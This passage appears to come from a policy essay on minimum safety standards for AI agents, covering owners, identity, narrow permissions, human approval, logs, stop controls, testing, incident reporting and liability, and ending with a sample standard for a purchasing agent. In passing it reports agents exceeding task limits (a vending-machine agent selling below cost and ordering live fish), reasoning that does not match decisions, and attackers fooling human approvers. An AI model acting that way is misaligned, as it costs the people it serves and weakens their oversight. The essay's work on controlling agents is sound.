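But an insurer's interests match the public's only where harm leads to a claim. If the refund agent pays the wrong person, the shop loses money and may claim. Customers it wrongly refuses and applicants a hiring agent treats unfairly will seldom sue, so their losses cost the insurer little. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base their prices, and they can protect themselves by capping payouts instead of demanding a safer agent.

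## What would a minimum standard for all agents contain?

No government or standards body has adopted a minimum safety standard that applies to every AI agent, but recent proposals overlap a good deal. Between them, they call for a responsible person, an identity for the agent, narrow permissions, defined limits, human approval of risky actions, logs, a way to stop the agent, tests and incident reports. They differ on who should do this work and how much of it a low-risk agent needs.

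### The main proposals

The most detailed list is in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. It is mainly a research agenda, but a companion report sets out ten voluntary principles for managing agents and divides the work on each among different parties. To keep an agent's permissions narrow, for example, the developer defines which actions fall outside the agent's task, the deployer adapts the permissions to its own business, and the cloud company supplies an isolated environment. The principles cover agents that malfunction or are misused or attacked, but not agents that pursue a harmful goal while working exactly as built.

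The Future Society, the policy group that doubted whether the European standards would fully cover agents, bases its proposal on the AI Act. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) presents the proposal, which spreads duties across model developers, agent providers and deployers. The model developer would map the general ways an agent could cause harm, the provider would work out specific scenarios, and the deployer might only have to fill in a form. Staes-Polet places particular responsibility on model developers because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

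The European Commission's chief scientific advisors and the European Group on Ethics published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on 16 November 2026. It recommends letting lower-risk uses of AI advance faster, while requiring stronger tests, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. It also calls on Europe to build the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. Reversibility is a useful addition because Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses without sorting them by whether a mistake can be undone.

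Two other proposals are for individual companies. *AgentStripes* (2026) is a scheme for rating agents against short definitions that an assessor can check. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a minimum for small and medium-sized companies. This minimum includes a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each, a permission model, an audit trail, a kill switch and a procedure for changes. The procedure covers prompts, tools and the sources an agent searches, as well as the model.

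### What developers publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). The share of entries with nothing public was highest for business platforms (66%) and lowest for chat agents (44%).

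| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |
| A documented isolated environment for the agent to run in | 9 |
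| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. The researchers relied on public documents up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Some developers may therefore have run tests that they never published, and a buyer can't tell their agents from untested ones.

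Disclosure about the underlying models has also worsened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that model developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

### A responsible person and an identity

A company could meet the first requirement by keeping a list of its agents and naming an owner for each, who has the authority and the login to switch it off. An inspector could check this by phoning the owner and asking for a demonstration. The argument for this requirement is mostly about incentives. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape what an agent does and none has a complete view of the risks. Nobody seems to have measured whether naming an owner reduces incidents. The owner could also become a scapegoat for a model update the provider never announced.

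To check an agent's identity, the inspector could pick ten past payments and ask which agent and version made each one, and on whose authority. Many companies would fail this check. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Outsiders have the same difficulty. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that a website can verify where they came from.

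Identity is harder to manage when an agent creates helper agents that exist for a few seconds, since each needs its own short-lived credentials. Knowing an agent's identity does not show whether it is safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends verifying an agent's credentials again when its model changes.

### Permissions and task limits

*AgentStripes* defines least privilege as limiting an agent's credentials, tools and data to what its current task requires. An inspector can test this by logging in as the agent, trying something forbidden and seeing whether other software blocks it. This test doesn't involve the language model, so the inspector can learn much more from a few attempts than from the same number of tests of the agent's judgement.

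The refusal has to come from outside the model, as Nannini and colleagues recommend. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) gives the same advice for agents that operate laboratory instruments, because a model may misapply the instructions in its prompt. It also recommends a common lock on every route anyone can use to change an instrument's state. Similarly, a spending cap in a shop's payment system is little use if the agent can also pay with a card saved in its browser.

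Narrow permissions have a cost, because an agent that lacks access has to ask for it, and each request interrupts someone.

Task limits restrict what an agent may do with its access. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A minimum price would have prevented the sales below cost, and a list of permitted goods would have blocked the fish order. An inspector can test both limits by trying to break them. Discounts are harder to limit because a good shopkeeper sometimes gives them, and there is no simple rule for when to do so.

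### Human approval

*AgentStripes* gives companies two options for consequential actions. They can make the action wait for a person's approval, or constrain it in another way so that a mistake can't do serious harm. The second option is important because people often approve requests without reading them.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Anthropic and Perplexity each told NIST that this "approval fatigue" is a core weakness, but the report gives no figures. Older evidence comes from hospitals. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of earlier studies, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but people who see many pointless warnings also learn to dismiss the next one.

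In Anthropic's data on its own users, which the Singapore report summarises, experienced users more often let the agent act without approval, but they also interrupt it more often. They may be watching the whole task instead of checking each step. The summary doesn't cover whether they interrupt at the right moments.

Few studies have examined this problem. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reviewed 50 studies of agent security and found that only three examined the boundary between the agent and its human operator. It also describes a trade-off for companies, because too many approval requests put people off using the agent and too few let unsafe actions through. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear approvers down or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

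A rule that "a person must approve" is therefore easy to meet and shows little about whether that person catches bad requests. A better check is to plant bad requests among the real ones and count how many the approver catches, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the approver catches all 20 planted requests, the company can be 95% confident that the approver misses fewer than about 14% of similar ones. This check takes staff time and works only if there are few enough real requests for people to read. A minimum standard should therefore require human approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, and use software limits for the rest.

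### Logs and a way to stop the agent

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* lists what a company may have to explain after an agent pays a refund: which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the refund and who could have stopped it. An inspector could pick a past refund at random and ask the company to answer those four questions from the log. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

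Anthropic discovered one of its models' break-ins late, which supports keeping logs for a long time. But logs also contain customers' details, which makes them worth stealing. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its decision, so an investigator can rely more on the record of tool calls than on the agent's explanation of them.

A stop control should work even if the agent malfunctions, so it has to run outside the agent. The company can test it by stopping the agent halfway through a task, counting any actions that follow and listing what is left unfinished. Staufer and colleagues found four autonomous agents with no documented stop option. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so an employee who suspects a problem with one agent may hesitate to shut them all down.

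The Singapore report also describes proposals for "undo" functions, including one from Google Cloud that would group an agent's actions into bundles it can reverse together. Undoing would work for a calendar entry but not for a parcel that has already shipped.

### Tests and incident reports

A company should be able to produce dated test results for the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions now in use. The deployer's own setting also matters. When Claude ran the vending machine with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better at Anthropic's offices but then lost money at the newspaper.

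Repeating every test after each edit would be too expensive, so a workable minimum must specify which changes require which tests. For changes that nobody makes deliberately, the Singapore report recommends saving copies of the agent's memory so the company can restore it, and monitoring drift with tools that don't rely on what the agent reports about itself.

The company could keep an incident register of harmful actions and near-misses, with the dates of each event, its discovery and any report of it. An inspector could check the register against records of refunds, complaints and blocked actions. The European advisers' statement supports learning from near-misses.

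*Regulating AI Agents* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, which can be hard to establish when the harm results from a combination of model, tools and settings. The Act also doesn't specifically require the provider of a high-risk system to report what its investigation found. A minimum standard for all agents could start the reporting period when someone discovers the harmful action, whatever its cause. This would produce more reports, many of them trivial, and an authority would need staff to read them.

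### One floor or several tiers

One advantage of a single minimum standard is that it doesn't depend on classifying the agent correctly. A deployer can turn a harmless agent into a dangerous one in a minute by connecting a payment tool. Staufer and colleagues describe how HubSpot's Breeze agents ask for approval by default, but can run without it once a customer sets them to start automatically. A minimum standard would also cover the refund agent, which faces few requirements under the AI Act. Most of the elements take little effort for a simple agent. One that only reads a calendar needs an owner and a short log, and takes no actions that need approval.

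Supporters of tiers reply that a minimum standard low enough for the calendar agent would do little to limit the risks of one that trades shares. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users give up more control, and would rule out the top tier. A Chinese policy described in Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) distinguishes decisions only the user makes, those the agent makes with the user's authorisation, and those it makes autonomously. Users must keep ultimate control over the autonomous decisions.

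Autonomy alone is a poor basis for tiers. An agent that sorts duplicate photos without asking is less dangerous than one that asks a tired accountant before every bank transfer. Nannini and colleagues look instead at the field an agent works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Tiers based on actions would add duties to a common minimum once an agent can spend money, delete records or contact strangers, and those duties would change as its permissions changed.

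### Fixed rules or required outcomes

With a fixed technical rule, a small company knows exactly what to do, and an inspector can check compliance in minutes. A rule such as "the payment system blocks orders above €500" also still holds when the provider replaces the model. But technical rules go out of date, and a company could follow all of them while its agent keeps buying the wrong things.

If a standard sets a required outcome, such as fewer than one wrong order in 100, companies can use whatever method works and improve on it later. EU product law sets required results for this reason. But it is hard to prove that an agent meets such a standard. For example, an office that makes ten purchases a week can't show from its own records that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 orders.

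Fixed limits work better for rare, expensive mistakes, which a company can block but which happen too rarely to measure. For common, cheap mistakes, such as ordering the wrong size of envelope, it is better to measure outcomes.

### Provider or deployer

The provider can fix a fault once for all its customers, and it understands the design, which a deployer such as a shop with six employees does not. But the deployer chooses the tools and permissions and sees the results. Staufer and colleagues conclude that with business platforms, neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

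The Digital Cooperation Organization's *The Emergence of Agentic AI* would make model providers liable for behaviour under stated uses and deployers liable for configuration and monitoring. This division seems right but incomplete. The provider would build the log, the stop control and safe default limits, and a deployer that loosened a default would be responsible for that decision. But *Regulating AI Agents* warns that information from the provider is not enough if the deployer has no technical means to monitor or override the agent. The AI Act's categories also mostly don't cover the makers of outside tools.

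Responsibility for harm that arises between agents is harder to assign. Gardhouse and Oueslati note in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the EU's code of practice for models acknowledges risks that emerge only when agents interact, but doesn't say whether model providers are responsible for them.

### New rules or existing liability

Opponents of new rules can point out that many laws already apply to agents. Steptoe's *AI Agents* lists the AI Act, data protection law and cybersecurity law among the EU rules that apply. Liability law doesn't require legislators to predict how agents will fail, and a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find the cheapest precaution. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning.

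But liability works only if a victim notices the harm and can prove its cause. The directive covers individuals' injuries, property damage and lost private data, but not a company's wasted spending or an applicant's lost chance of a job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls the methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility "still nascent".

The two approaches depend on each other more than this dispute suggests. Unless an agent has an identity and a log, a claimant may be unable to show which agent acted or who had configured it. Even people who would leave the rest to the courts therefore have a good reason to make at least those two elements compulsory.

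### Illustration: a minimum for a purchasing agent

**This is an illustration, not an official standard.** A design firm with 20 employees uses an agent to buy office supplies online. The agent may spend up to €500 a day in total, so it can't avoid the limit by splitting an order. The agent is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Another firm might reasonably choose different figures from those below.

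| Element | Minimum | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | The office manager owns the agent and can switch it off; a deputy covers absences | Phone without warning and ask for a demonstration |
| Identity | The agent has its own login and payment card | Trace five past orders to the agent and its version |
| Permissions | It can use supplier websites and its own mailbox, but not client files or the main bank account | Try to open each with the agent's login |
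| Task limits | €500 a day; listed goods only; no subscriptions; delivery to the office | Attempt 20 forbidden orders; the card or ordering software must block all of them |
| Human approval | The manager approves new suppliers and goods that the firm can't return | Plant two bad requests a month |
| Logs | The firm keeps every tool call, order and approval for two years | Reconstruct one random order a month |
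| Stop control | One button blocks the card and ends the task | Use it halfway through an order every three months |
| Tests | 300 realistic orders: none outside the limits, and at least 285 with the right item, quantity and address | Match the dated results to the current version |
| Incidents | The manager records wrong orders and blocked attempts, and tells the provider about serious ones within two days | Compare the register with returns and card statements |

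The provider would supply the login, log and stop control, and run the 300 tests. The firm would set the limits and repeat a sample of the tests with its own suppliers. Later changes would trigger the following:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or surrounding software | Repeat all 300 tests before the agent buys anything |
| New tool, wider permission or higher spending limit | The manager approves the change; repeat the limit checks and all 300 tests |
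| New supplier | The manager approves it and watches the first three orders |
| Urgent security fix | Install it immediately; repeat the limit checks that day and the 300 tests within a week |
| Growing memory | Run 50 fixed orders a month on the firm's own copy; if more than five fail, restore the last good memory |
| Serious incident | Stop the agent, save its log and memory, fix the cause and repeat all the tests |

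If the manager reads the card statement every week, the card limit ensures that the agent can waste at most €3,500 before someone has a chance to notice, whichever model it runs on. The 300 tests support a much weaker claim, that the agent tries to break its limits in fewer than about 1% of similar orders. Neither the card limit nor the tests would stop the agent from telling a supplier something confidential that an employee had sent to the agent's mailbox.
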